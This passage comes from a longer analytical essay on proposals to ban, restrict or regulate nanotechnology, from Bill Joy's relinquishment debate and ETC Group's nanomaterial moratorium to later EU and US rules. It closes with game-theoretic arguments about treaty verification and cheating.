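Mark Gubrud's earlier plan, which would have restricted large arsenals but not civilian work, is closer to Version A than to Version B. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann, who wrote about military nanotechnology in the journal *Security Dialogue* in 2004, also favoured preventive arms control, in which countries agree on limits before anyone deploys the weapons.

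### Would a halt disarm the careful?

The philosopher Max More thought a worldwide ban was utopian if it depended on everyone agreeing, and dystopian if somebody had to impose it by force. Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, worried that people who obeyed a ban would lose ground to those who ignored it. Freitas (2006) took a similar view of banning the whole field, arguing in *Molecular Manufacturing*, much as Drexler had, that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups most likely to develop defences.

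He supported this with an example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. In 1875 Britain, then the world's leading power, barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. Reynolds argued that, as a result, German rockets later fell on London rather than British ones on Germany. The example is weaker than it sounds because, by Reynolds's own account, the law applied only to private experiments, so the British government could still have developed rockets. It was also a law in only one country, so it is better evidence about the dangers of stopping alone than about a treaty that other countries had signed.

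Some of Joy's allies answered the claim that a ban would hand the technology to terrorists. Howard argued that terrorists can obtain weapons of mass destruction only by taking materials and knowledge from a highly developed industry. If the leading countries never created that industry, there would be much less to steal. This argument is persuasive for small groups, at least while the technology still needs expensive equipment, but less so for a large country that can pay for its own research.

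Joy answered differently, citing the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States had realised that such weapons were very hard to create but easy to copy, so developing them would add to the threats against it. If assemblers were just as easy to copy, a country that built them first might soon regret it. But the United States gave up little of value when it stopped making germ weapons, whereas a country that gave up assemblers might lose cheap solar power and new medical treatments, which Joy listed among the possible benefits. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, added that the Soviet Union and several other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded their programmes.

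Joy wasn't persuaded by the argument about defences either. Late in 2000 he replied to Freitas that a shield against replicators seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. This was their main disagreement. A ban on the research behind shields might be disastrous if shields would work and could be made safe, but defenders would lose little from a ban if shields would be as dangerous as Joy believed. Nobody had built a replicator or a shield, so neither man could test his view.

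### Narrower kinds of relinquishment

Several critics were willing to give up part of the technology. Ray Kurzweil called for "fine-grained relinquishment", which would forbid particular dangerous applications but allow the rest. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had started in the 1980s, drew up guidelines for developers along the same lines, and by June 2000 they had reached draft 3.7. Their central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could meet it with safeguards like those Drexler had described in 1986, such as making replicators depend on a "vitamin" available only in the laboratory or limiting the number of copies. The guidelines provided a definition, but they were voluntary and included no inspectors or penalties.

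Drexler eventually supported a prohibition of this narrow kind. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix wrote that building "anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine" could and should be prohibited. Freitas welcomed this as partly echoing his own proposal. By 2006 he was willing to consider a permanent ban as well as a moratorium, and he wanted national and international authorities to enforce it with legal and economic sanctions, which his earlier paper had not mentioned.

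Freitas compared this with how governments treat explosives. Anyone can buy a highway flare, only licensed professionals may use some larger fireworks, and treaties limit nuclear explosives to a handful of countries. He expected governments to sort the products of molecular manufacturing in the same way. He and Ralph Merkle had already predicted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that governments everywhere would regulate artificial replicators very tightly. They doubted that the American drugs regulator, which could already refuse to license medical products, would ever approve for general use a non-biological device that could copy itself or evolve inside a patient.

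A description of gray goo from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas quoted, could help negotiators draw the line. A runaway replicator would need to combine five abilities in one small package. It would have to

- move through the environment,
- protect itself with a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light,
- carry its own blueprints and the computers to read them,
- break down whatever material it found, and
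- build new machines from the results.

The fabricators in a nanofactory have only the last of these five abilities and stop working if someone unplugs them. An inspector who found a machine with all five would have strong evidence of a breach. But a nanofactory that can build almost anything might also be able to build a runaway replicator if given the design. A government enforcing the ban would have to control designs as well as machines, and a design can be a computer file. The Center worried about irresponsible hobbyists because so many people had already written and released computer viruses.

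A narrow ban is still much easier to defend than relinquishment of the whole field. Gray goo has almost no commercial or military value, according to the Center, so companies and armies would give up very little by obeying. The ban would also allow the defensive robots that Freitas proposed, because they could not copy themselves. But the ban would not address the cheap, fast production of ordinary weapons, which Drexler had come to consider the greater danger.

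### Social pressure and regulation across borders

John Seely Brown, a computer scientist at Xerox, and the writer Paul Duguid thought Joy had neglected the social forces that shape a technology. Joy treated the new technologies as if they would stay on their present course unless people deliberately stopped them, but customers, courts, regulators and protesters often change what companies develop and how quickly they can sell it.

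Joy mentioned a case that supports both sides. The American public was uneasy about genetically modified food and seemed to object to its sale without labels. Yet more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its maize already contained genes from other species. Public pressure was affecting how companies could sell the food, but it had come too late to keep the crops out of the fields. Such a delay may be acceptable with soybeans, because farmers can plant a different variety next year. It would be much more serious with a replicator that nobody could recall. Joy could also have replied that warnings like his are among the social forces Brown and Duguid had in mind.

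Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, took the danger as seriously as Joy did. He thought even a low probability of such a large catastrophe justified dramatic action. But he believed that moratoria "cannot and will not be implemented", because the same technologies could cure diseases and provide new sources of energy. Countries would also want to study possible weapons to defend themselves against anyone who broke the rules. Giving up a technology also carries risks, since new medical and industrial techniques might protect people from epidemics, climate change or an asteroid.

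Hughes wanted international agencies with the power to verify compliance, and "compelling sanctions" for countries that broke the rules. He regarded professional codes like Foresight's as useful first steps that could provide some time, and thought export controls in the most advanced countries could provide more.

Hughes's own examples show how difficult this would be. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections at any time and place under the strategic arms treaties of the early 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency could investigate suspected weapons programmes, but the United Nations struggled to make Iraq, Iran and North Korea cooperate. International food standards were voluntary. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention but remained a party to the treaty. Hughes mistakenly wrote that it had withdrawn,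 but the rejection still supports his point that governments resist inspectors who might see commercial or military secrets.

If no international body can make powerful countries obey a moratorium, none is likely to make them obey strict regulation either. Hughes acknowledged this problem and wanted to strengthen the international bodies. Regulation has a practical advantage over a moratorium because countries that accept it can still benefit from the technology. During the negotiations over biological weapons, developing countries insisted that the agreement help them acquire biotechnology for peaceful use. A regulator can offer such help in exchange for inspections, but an organisation enforcing Howard's total ban would have no permitted nanotechnology to share.

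### What Joy proposed later

By December 2003, Joy was more willing to talk about staying ahead. He said in a *Wired* interview that the technologies would not stop themselves, and that people should "do whatever we can to give the good guys a head start". Freitas treated this as an admission that relinquishment would not work. The remark sounds much closer to Drexler's plan than to Joy's original article, though someone who wants a head start may also want to restrict what everyone else can do.

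Joy later suggested requiring companies that wanted to do dangerous work to insure themselves against a catastrophe. Insurers would charge more for riskier work, which would give companies a financial reason to choose safer designs, such as a machine that cannot survive outside the laboratory. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the laboratories, because they would have to pay for an accident. This would help fill a gap in Joy's first proposal, which lacked anyone with both the means and the motive to check.

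But Joy had already cited a serious objection to this approach in a footnote to his 2000 article. The engineer David Forrest had considered strict liability, a legal rule under which a developer pays for any damage it causes, even if it was not careless. Forrest argued that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody subject to the rule should develop nanotechnology. An insurer could not cover that cost either, and nobody would survive to make a claim. Insurance could work for smaller accidents, such as a leak that contaminates one valley. It would do little about a secret government programme, because a government that hides its work from inspectors would also hide it from insurers.

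## What became of the call for a moratorium on nanomaterials?

ETC Group's campaign grew out of a March 2002 meeting at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had invited researchers from Rice University to explain what nanomaterials might do in the environment. Mark Wiesner, an environmental engineer, told officials that nanoparticles had built up in the livers of laboratory animals and that living cells had absorbed them. If bacteria took them up, the particles could enter the food chain. He also wondered whether carbon nanotubes, which are long and needle-like, might be "the next asbestos". Nanotubes mostly stuck together in clumps, so they were unlikely to reach the lungs as single fibres, but other researchers were looking for ways to separate them.

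ETC Group's *No Small Matter!*, published in July 2002, asked the heads of state due to meet at the Johannesburg summit on sustainable development to declare "an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials". The heads of state did not declare one. The Foresight Institute's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials*, a short notice on its website, carried the tag "from the ban-it-first-ask-questions-later dept."

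ETC did not explain what "new" meant, but it distinguished "old-nano" products, such as the particles in cosmetics and sprays, from "new-nano" products, such as sensors and new forms of carbon. A halt to new nanomaterials might therefore have spared sunscreens, although ETC complained about them too. Nanophase, a company near Chicago, had shipped more than 250 tons of zinc oxide nanoparticles the year before and could not have told from the communiqué whether it had to stop.

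### The scope of the halt

In January 2003, ETC Group presented an 80-page report, *The Big Down*, at the World Social Forum in Brazil. The report repeated the call for a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials and added that molecular manufacturing "must not proceed—even in the laboratory" without broad public understanding and assessment.

Several publications described a broader proposal. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* described a comprehensive global moratorium on developing nanotechnology, and Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* described a moratorium on research. A New York Times story, as summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *From Nanotechnology's Sidelines, One More Warning* (2003), said the halt would cover both research and commercialisation. But *The Big Down* would have let a university go on making and testing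 nanotubes. It proposed barring laboratories only from molecular manufacturing, which hardly any were attempting. The reporters seem to have treated the two demands as one.

ETC Group had changed its position by April 2003. Its *No Small Matter II* (2003) called for an immediate moratorium on the laboratory use of synthetic nanoparticles and urged governments to consider extending the halt to products that reach people through their skin, lungs or digestive systems. The group wrote that it had wanted laboratories included since 2002, but in its 2002 communiqué it asked only for a halt to commercial production.

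The new priorities were odd, since the firmest demand now applied to the laboratories that could find out whether the particles were harmful. ETC Group was worried about laboratory staff. Some institutions had no safety rules for making nanoparticles, while at least one told its workers to treat them as carefully as HIV. Critics objected that nobody could prove a particle safe if laboratories were not allowed to test it. ETC Group replied that the halt could be short. Work would resume once scientists had agreed on "best practices" for handling nanoparticles and governments had adopted them, along with monitoring and reporting rules. This condition was much clearer than "broad societal understanding", though an exemption for toxicology would have answered the critics more directly.

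The demands kept growing. In November 2004 ETC Group asked governments to take food, feed and drinks containing manufactured nanoparticles off the shelves until they had suitable rules. In a later, undated statement, it called for a moratorium on the commercial use or environmental release of nanomaterials, and for an outright ban on "self-assembling" ones. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure when the conditions are right. *The Big Down* had explained that nanotubes and buckyballs, the football-shaped carbon molecules, form in this way. Read literally, the ban would have permanently covered the industry's best-known products, which the moratorium would have covered only for a time.

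### Who was to enforce it

ETC wanted governments to declare the moratorium, so their regulators would presumably have enforced it. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that Pat Mooney, the group's executive director, said bodies like the United Nations would help ensure compliance worldwide, but he didn't say how. ETC had just complained that the UN lost its ability to monitor multinational companies when it disbanded its Centre on Transnational Corporations in the early 1990s. The group proposed a replacement that would only monitor, report and advise.

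Mooney cared more about a treaty, the International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies (ICENT), than about either halt. The treaty was to be legally binding and to cover every important new technology. By 2004, when ETC Group published *The Little Big Down*, it wanted the convention to create an international body that would track and evaluate new technologies, and accept or reject them and their products.

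Safety would have been only one of the grounds for rejection. ETC Group wanted evaluators to ask who owned a technology, who would benefit, whether there were alternatives, and who would pay if it did harm. It gave the example of tyres strengthened with nanoparticles, which might last longer and need less natural rubber. That would be good for the environment but could ruin rubber tappers in Thailand and Malaysia. ETC did not claim that the tappers' jobs should always come first, but an ICENT panel could presumably have rejected a safe tyre because it threatened their livelihoods.

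No chemicals regulator had the power to impose a moratorium on nanomaterials, and governments that had just started funding nanotechnology research had little reason to create that power. The ETC Group never published a draft treaty with voting rules, inspectors or penalties, and governments never negotiated one.

### How much anyone knew in 2003

ETC based its case on the precautionary principle. In its version, governments should act to prevent harm before scientists are certain of it, and whoever wants to introduce a technology must show that it is safe. There was very little evidence on whether nanomaterials were safe. Vicki Colvin, who directed the nanotechnology centre at Rice, wrote that her group had been "stunned" to find no toxicology studies devoted to synthetic nanomaterials.

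Three teams had tested carbon nanotubes on animals by the spring of 2003. Researchers in Warsaw put them into the windpipes of guinea pigs, found no harm after four weeks, and concluded that working with nanotubes was unlikely to pose any health risk. A NASA team found nanotubes more toxic than quartz dust, which causes the lung disease silicosis. A team at the chemical company DuPont found them less toxic than quartz dust, with effects that seemed to fade after about two months. None of the teams followed the animals beyond 90 days or had them inhale the nanotubes naturally, partly because nanotubes could cost $750 a gram.

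More was known about titanium dioxide, but the results were hard to apply to people wearing sunscreen. In 1997 scientists from Oxford and Montreal had extracted nanoparticles from ordinary sunscreens and found that they damaged the DNA of human cells. The particles touch living cells directly in a dish, but on the body they must first get through a layer of dead skin, and nobody was sure how many did. Some manufacturers had already coated their particles to make them less reactive. Colvin told an interviewer that she used sunscreen and did not worry much about it, though she wanted thorough tests. She thought workers exposed for decades were more likely to fall ill.

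Later research supported some of ETC's fears and not others. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues reported in *Nature Nanotechnology* that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation when injected into the abdomens of mice. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. The European Union's scientific advisers concluded that titanium dioxide and zinc oxide nanoparticles in sunscreen were safe on skin, but advised against sprays that people might inhale. Without a moratorium, companies sold both harmful and harmless nanomaterials, whereas a halt to all nanomaterials would have stopped both until someone could tell them apart.

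### Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the unions

Greenpeace UK wanted a narrower moratorium, on releasing nanoparticles into the environment until there was clear evidence that this was safe for people and nature. In July 2003 its charitable trust published Arnall's *Future Technologies, Today's Choices*, a survey it had commissioned from Imperial College London. Greenpeace's chief scientist, Doug Parr, wrote in the foreword that companies and regulators should treat new nanomaterials as hazardous until shown otherwise. He also suggested that a citizens' jury help set research priorities.

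A rule about release would have affected some products much more than others. Sunscreen washes off in the sea, so its makers would have had to stop making it or change the recipe. The nanotubes in a tennis racket stay fixed in the frame at least until somebody throws it away. Such a rule would have matched the likely routes of exposure better than ETC's distinction between new and old materials.

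In May 2006 Friends of the Earth called for a moratorium on further sales of sunscreens, cosmetics and personal care products containing engineered nanomaterials, and for the withdrawal of those already on sale, until companies had done safety studies and governments had written suitable rules. In March 2008 it demanded a similar moratorium for food, food packaging and farm chemicals. At its 2007 congress, the international food workers' union, the IUF, had called for a halt to nanotechnology in food and farming. In its June 2008 resolution, the European Trade Union Confederation preferred a rule of "no data, no market" to a halt. Under this rule, a company could not sell a nanomaterial without safety information.

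This rule is close to a moratorium on each untested material. It is much easier to administer than a halt to the whole industry, because each company can end the halt for its own product by doing the tests. Parr had already cited the principle in 2003, taking it from the EU's plans for ordinary chemicals.

### How industry and governments replied

Companies were hostile at first. The director of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an American trade group, called the Greenpeace report "industrial terrorism", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Greenpeace Wades Into Nano Debate With Report That Calls For Caution* (2003). A year later the organisers of an industry congress in Munich invited Greenpeace to speak. Chemistry World reported that delegates thought it wiser to work with environmental groups than to repeat the fight over genetically modified food, but few supported a moratorium. One delegate,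 Harry Heinzelmann, objected that nobody can prove a risk doesn't exist. He was right, but drug regulators manage without such proof by requiring specified tests and then weighing the risks against the benefits, so Greenpeace could have met his objection by naming the tests.

The best-known warning about enforcement is the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (February 2003). The Center argued that a worldwide shutdown of molecular nanotechnology would drive research underground and could create a dangerous black market. It also complained that ETC had treated very different technologies as if they were one. Its own warning applies only to molecular nanotechnology. Somebody might well pay for an illegal nanofactory if one existed, but much of a black market in transparent sunscreen seems unlikely when white sunscreen is legal,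 cheap and effective.

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. SGR (2003), a British organisation of scientists concerned with ethics, warned the inquiry that policy-makers might mishandle the real risks of some nanoparticles, or that fear of gray goo might deprive people of the whole field's benefits. The two academies reported in July 2004. GMWatch (2004), a campaign site, emphasised that the academies had agreed with ETC about gaps in the rules.

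The academies did not recommend a general moratorium, but several of their proposals were stricter than anything then in force. They wanted factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous, which was almost exactly what Parr had asked for. Chemicals in nanoparticle form would count as new substances, and an independent scientific committee would have to approve nanoparticle ingredients before companies put them in consumer products. The academies also proposed a conditional moratorium on one use, although few people called it that. Engineers hoped to clean polluted soil and water by releasing loose nanoparticles into them, and the academies wanted to prohibit this until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

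The American government was by then one of the industry's main backers. Both ETC and Greenpeace put its nanotechnology budget at $710 million, but they disagreed about how much of this went on safety. ETC Group gave the share for environmental implications as 2.9 per cent:

0.029 × $710 million ≈ $20.6 million.

Arnall's report put spending on environmental impact assessment at only $500,000, about a fortieth of ETC's figure. The two figures need not conflict, because ETC's also included environmental applications, such as using nanoparticles to clean up pollution. By either figure, the government was spending at least thirty times as much on the rest of the programme.

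In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years and required them to support research on ethical, legal and environmental questions. It did not set a minimum share of the money for safety research or give any regulator new powers over products. The programme's head, Mihail Roco, had already told reporters that officials were dealing with the concerns ETC had raised.

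### Asking companies, and then requiring them to answer

The British and US governments did not know which nanomaterials companies were making, so both began with voluntary reporting. Britain's environment department ran its scheme from September 2006 to September 2008 and received thirteen submissions, eleven from companies and two from universities. The EPA opened its programme in January 2008. By that December, 29 companies and trade associations had described 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to help develop new safety data. The EPA estimated that the programme had missed about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market.

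Companies had little reason to take part. Reporting might draw attention to their products and give away information to competitors, and they lost nothing by keeping quiet.

Since 2013 France has required anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form to declare it to the government. Those who don't can be fined up to €3,000, plus €300 a day until they do. In the first year more than 900 companies and laboratories declared about 500,000 tonnes, much of it long-established materials such as carbon black, the soot-like powder in car tyres. Many declarations were poor, and in 2020 the French health and safety agency complained that it could not use much of the data to assess risks. Still, even with a modest fine, far more firms reported under the French rule than had accepted two governments' invitations to report. Belgium and Denmark also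 set up compulsory registers, and in 2017 the EPA adopted a one-time reporting rule.

### European rules up to 2026

The European Commission argued in 2008 that existing laws already covered nanomaterials in principle. The European Parliament disagreed, and in April 2009 it asked for a policy of "no data, no market". The EU introduced rules for cosmetics first. Since July 2013, cosmetics companies have had to mark nanomaterials on the ingredient list with the word "nano" in brackets and, for most uses, notify the Commission six months before they start selling the product. Preservatives, colourings and sunscreen filters need prior approval instead, so sunscreen makers may use titanium dioxide nanoparticles only on terms that the EU has approved.

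Food rules took longer. In 2010 the European Parliament voted to keep foods made with nanotechnology off the market until regulators had approved suitable tests, which was almost the moratorium Friends of the Earth had demanded. The proposed law failed in 2011 because Parliament and national governments could not agree about cloned animals. Food labels have had to identify engineered nanomaterials since December 2014, and since 2018 companies have needed authorisation before selling food that contains them as a new ingredient.

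The EU's general chemicals law, REACH, has specifically required information about nanoforms since January 2020. A company must register a substance only if it makes or imports at least one tonne a year. That threshold leaves out some of the trade. In 2002, for example, nanotube companies were taking orders of less than 100 grams.

In 2024 the Commission banned twelve nanomaterials from cosmetics, including forms of gold, silver, copper and platinum, after its scientific advisers raised concerns about them. New products containing them could not enter the market after 1 February 2025, and shops had to stop selling existing ones by 1 November. But in July 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the six-month notification for cosmetics as part of a package to reduce paperwork, and negotiators were still discussing it at the start of 2026. A wider revision of REACH, planned for the end of 2025,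 was delayed into 2026.

### A halt that one country could enforce

A government could have stopped sales of many nanomaterials in 2003 with the laws and inspectors it already had. Sunscreens count as medicines in the United States, and manufacturers may use only the active ingredients that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows. In 1999 the FDA decided that titanium dioxide nanoparticles were a finer grade of an ingredient it had already approved, not a new one, and noted that it knew of no evidence that they were unsafe. Classing them as a new ingredient would have imposed a moratorium on their use in sunscreens, without a treaty, until manufacturers had supplied enough evidence for approval.

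There were also few companies to watch. ETC counted about 140 nanoparticle manufacturers in the world and sixteen major producers of carbon nanotubes. Sellers advertised what they sold. An inspector who doubted a label could buy the product and send it to a laboratory with an electron microscope. French inspectors and consumer groups later did this with sweets and cosmetics, and found nanoparticles that the labels did not mention. A company that broke the rules would have risked a recall and its reputation for a small benefit, such as a slightly more transparent cream.

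Measuring particle size would have caused some trouble. In 2003 an official at the American standards institute said laboratories used between five and ten methods, and their results could differ by a factor of two. A particle that measured 70 nanometres by one method might measure 140 by another and fall outside the rule. Powders also contain particles of different sizes. Regulators can deal with both problems by choosing a method and a threshold. In 2011 the Commission recommended counting a material as nano if at least half its particles, by number, were between 1 and 100 nanometres across. Agencies still argue about borderline powders, though they no longer dispute that a sales rule is possible.

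A country that adopted the moratorium alone would also have protected its own people, unlike one that gave up assembler research alone. France later acted alone on titanium dioxide (E171), a food additive that had whitened sweets, chewing gum and icing for decades and consists partly of nanoparticles. A French study of rats in 2017 linked it to early changes in the gut that could lead to cancer. In 2019 the government suspended the sale of food containing E171 for a year from 1 January 2020, and later renewed the suspension. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in May 2021 that it could no longer consider the additive safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU banned E171 from food in 2022. The French suspension shows that a single country could temporarily halt sales under ordinary food law, though it did not test ETC's full proposal, since fewer than half the particles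 in E171 are small enough to count as nano.

Governments in 2003 lacked the will to impose a moratorium more than the means to enforce one. More than thirty of them had started nanotechnology programmes, and forecasters predicted a trillion-dollar market by 2015. Weak evidence also held them back, since three short studies with conflicting results were a poor basis for closing an industry. A halt to laboratory research would have been harder to enforce than a halt to sales, but most of the campaigners' demands concerned products on sale.

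### Did the campaign make a difference?

Some safety research and regulation would have come without any campaign. Scientists had begun to worry before ETC did. The Rice researchers spoke to the EPA four months before the first call for a moratorium, and Vyvyan Howard, a toxicologist at the University of Liverpool, had co-edited a book on the dangers of nanoparticles in 1999. REACH grew out of an EU review of all chemicals that was under way by 2001.

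The strongest evidence that ETC sped up government action comes from Britain. In April 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles had read *The Big Down* and was alarmed. The story made nanotechnology a national subject, and within two months the government commissioned the two academies' inquiry. Ministers probably would not have moved so quickly otherwise. They were slower to act on the inquiry's advice, and in 2007 their own science council criticised them for spending too little on safety research.

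In the United States, the threat of a backlash may have mattered more than the proposed moratorium. Colvin told a congressional committee in April 2003 that nanotechnology could go from "wow" to "yuck", as genetically modified food had, and she asked for money to study the risks. Federal spending on environmental, health and safety research rose from about $35 million in 2005 to about $90 million in 2010, or from roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the nanotechnology budget. By then companies, insurers and many scientists also wanted the research, so it is unclear how much of the increase campaigners caused.

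The link to European law is easier to trace, though the law is tied more to the milder demand of the unions and Greenpeace than to ETC's. Carl Schlyter, a Swedish Green politician, drafted the European Parliament's 2009 resolution, and the cosmetics rules passed the same year. Those rules required labels and advance notice, but not the halt to sales that Friends of the Earth had demanded.

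## What would have made a halt credible?

A country acting alone could have stopped the sale of nano-sunscreen, but a halt to assembler research would have depended on promises from its rivals. Economists and political scientists have studied such promises for decades, mostly those about weapons, trade and pollution. Their work helps explain which of the proposed limits on nanotechnology could have lasted.

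### When cheating pays

Suppose a country has promised to stop and is now considering a secret programme. If nobody detects the programme, the country gains *g*. If somebody does, it gains nothing and loses *L*. With *p* as the chance of detection, the country does better to keep its promise when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *g*, which rearranges to *p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*).

The cod skipper faced the same condition, in a shorter form because his *L* already included the confiscated catch.

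Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful secret programme is worth 10 to a country and the penalty for detection is 30. To deter the country, the chance of detection has to exceed 10/40, or 25 per cent. If the programme would instead bring a decisive military advantage worth 1,000, the same penalty deters only if the chance of detection exceeds 1,000/1,030, or about 97 per cent. Other countries could bring the threshold back to 25 per cent by raising the penalty to 3,000, but they may have no way to hurt a large country that much.

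Doubt about the penalty has a similar effect. If the country in the first case thinks the others would carry out their threat only one time in ten, the loss it expects falls from 30 to 3, and the threshold rises from 25 to 77 per cent (10/13). For someone who doesn't mind dying, *L* may be zero, and then the threshold is 100 per cent. Inspectors can't deter such a person and would have to find the laboratory before the work succeeded.

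### Many laboratories and little time

A halt to assembler research would have had to hold in every capable laboratory at once. If 100 secret projects each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Closing half of the projects would reduce that chance only to about 39 per cent, and inspectors would have to close 95 to bring it below 5 per cent.

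The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because the main doubt about molecular manufacturing in 2000 was whether anyone could make it work, and that doubt applied to every laboratory. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no project can succeed with the knowledge of the time, and that otherwise each has a 10 per cent chance. Each project still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about 10 per cent. The danger from having many projects would have become much greater once somebody had shown that assemblers were possible.

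Detection also has to come early enough for other countries to act. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a project each month, they have a 92 per cent chance of finding one that takes two years, but only a 27 per cent chance of finding one that takes three months. If other countries then need six months to respond, inspectors have to find the two-year project within its first eighteen months, which lowers their chance to 85 per cent, and they cannot find the three-month project in time.

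Countries that signed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s could expect some warning of a violation. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and that the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. A programme to develop the first assembler would probably have given similar warning, though later copies might have given almost none.

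### What else the inspectors would have seen

Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why countries rarely agree to limit their weapons, since a country could remove that fear by letting in enough inspectors. In their mathematical model, one state may arm, and another can respond by arming too or by attacking. For a deal to work, inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterrence requires a 60 per cent chance of detection, but the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 40 per cent chance, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

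In the model, the two states can always make a deal if inspections reveal nothing else of military value, however large the gain from cheating. With perfect monitoring, the second state learns of a breach at once and can respond as it would have done without a treaty. Cheating therefore leaves a state no better off than having no treaty, and as long as both comply they save the cost of an arms race. This is a problem for the argument that a ban on assemblers must fail because the gain from cheating is so large. But the model assumes that enough access can make detection certain and that only states can cheat. Drexler's microscopic replicator and his hacker in a basement would break both assumptions.

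Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. But its government obstructed inspectors during the 1990s, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. A thorough inspection might have shown that he had no weapons, but it might also have shown his enemies how to reach him. Recordings of his meetings support the view that he feared a coup, though other scholars have argued that he wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had weapons.

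The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can make inspections less likely to expose secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed access to a single production site, where a sensor could detect a banned missile leaving but would not reveal the design of any other missile made there.

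A similar instrument might have worked for Freitas's proposal. An inspector would only need to know whether a machine could find its own materials and copy itself outdoors. Joy had foreseen that inspections would threaten companies' secrets. A sensor could not have protected those secrets, because it cannot check what chemists have learned.

Howard's Version B would have given the inspections to an international organisation. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a country was complying. But both sides would have to trust it, and after Iraq a government would have had good reason to suspect that some inspectors were spies.

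A total ban would be easier to inspect than a partial one, as a footnote in the same paper illustrates. If the great powers of the 1920s had banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, inspectors would not have needed to work out whether a factory was making tractors or preparing to make tanks, but those countries would have had to do without tractors. Howard's total ban on nanotechnology would likewise have made inspection easier, but it would have ruled out every peaceful use.

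### Peaceful work and forbidden work

How bad this trade-off is depends largely on two features of the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when outsiders can't easily tell its civilian use from its military use, and they see more that is unrelated to the inspection when armies and companies use it widely.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also produce material for bombs, and outsiders cannot tell from a satellite photograph which it is making. But there are few such plants, and they are separate from most other industry and military bases, so many governments have accepted close inspection of their nuclear sites. Warships are much more common, and inspecting them could expose other secrets in their ports, but a spy can distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship without going aboard.

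Between 1978 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Weapons were hard to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft, because a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Armies and companies were also using satellites for so many purposes by then that American officials thought close inspections would reveal too much.

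The difficulty can also change with time. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and space rockets stood on well-known launch pads, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for this change, but the rockets had also become easier to tell apart.

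In 2000, research towards assemblers resembled uranium enrichment in that few people were doing it and it was hard to distinguish from peaceful work, but it gave inspectors nothing like an enrichment plant to inspect. Nanofactories in general use would have had the same two disadvantages as satellites, because the same machine could have made medicines or missile parts and almost everyone would have had a use for it. The foraging replicator would have been an exception, because it had no obvious civilian use.

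Governments can avoid some of these problems by forbidding an act instead of a machine. They could, for example, allow spacecraft that can wreck a satellite but forbid wrecking one. Other countries would see a breach only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable when the damage is a few satellites, but a runaway replicator might leave them no chance to respond.

Nanomaterials were already in general use by 2002, but this was not a major obstacle to enforcing a halt to sales, because regulators could test the products without visiting a factory.

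### Easy treaties and hard ones

Countries keep most of the treaties they sign, although few treaties include serious penalties. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded that most breaches come from vague wording, lack of money or staff, or changes governments could not control. They thought other countries should help these governments comply instead of punishing them. If they were right, the lack of penalties in the nanotechnology proposals was not a serious fault.

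Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argued that governments' record of complying with treaties was misleading. They imagined a school board member who had supported cuts to music lessons. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that kept its budget, finds no difference, and concludes that orchestras need fewer rehearsals. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

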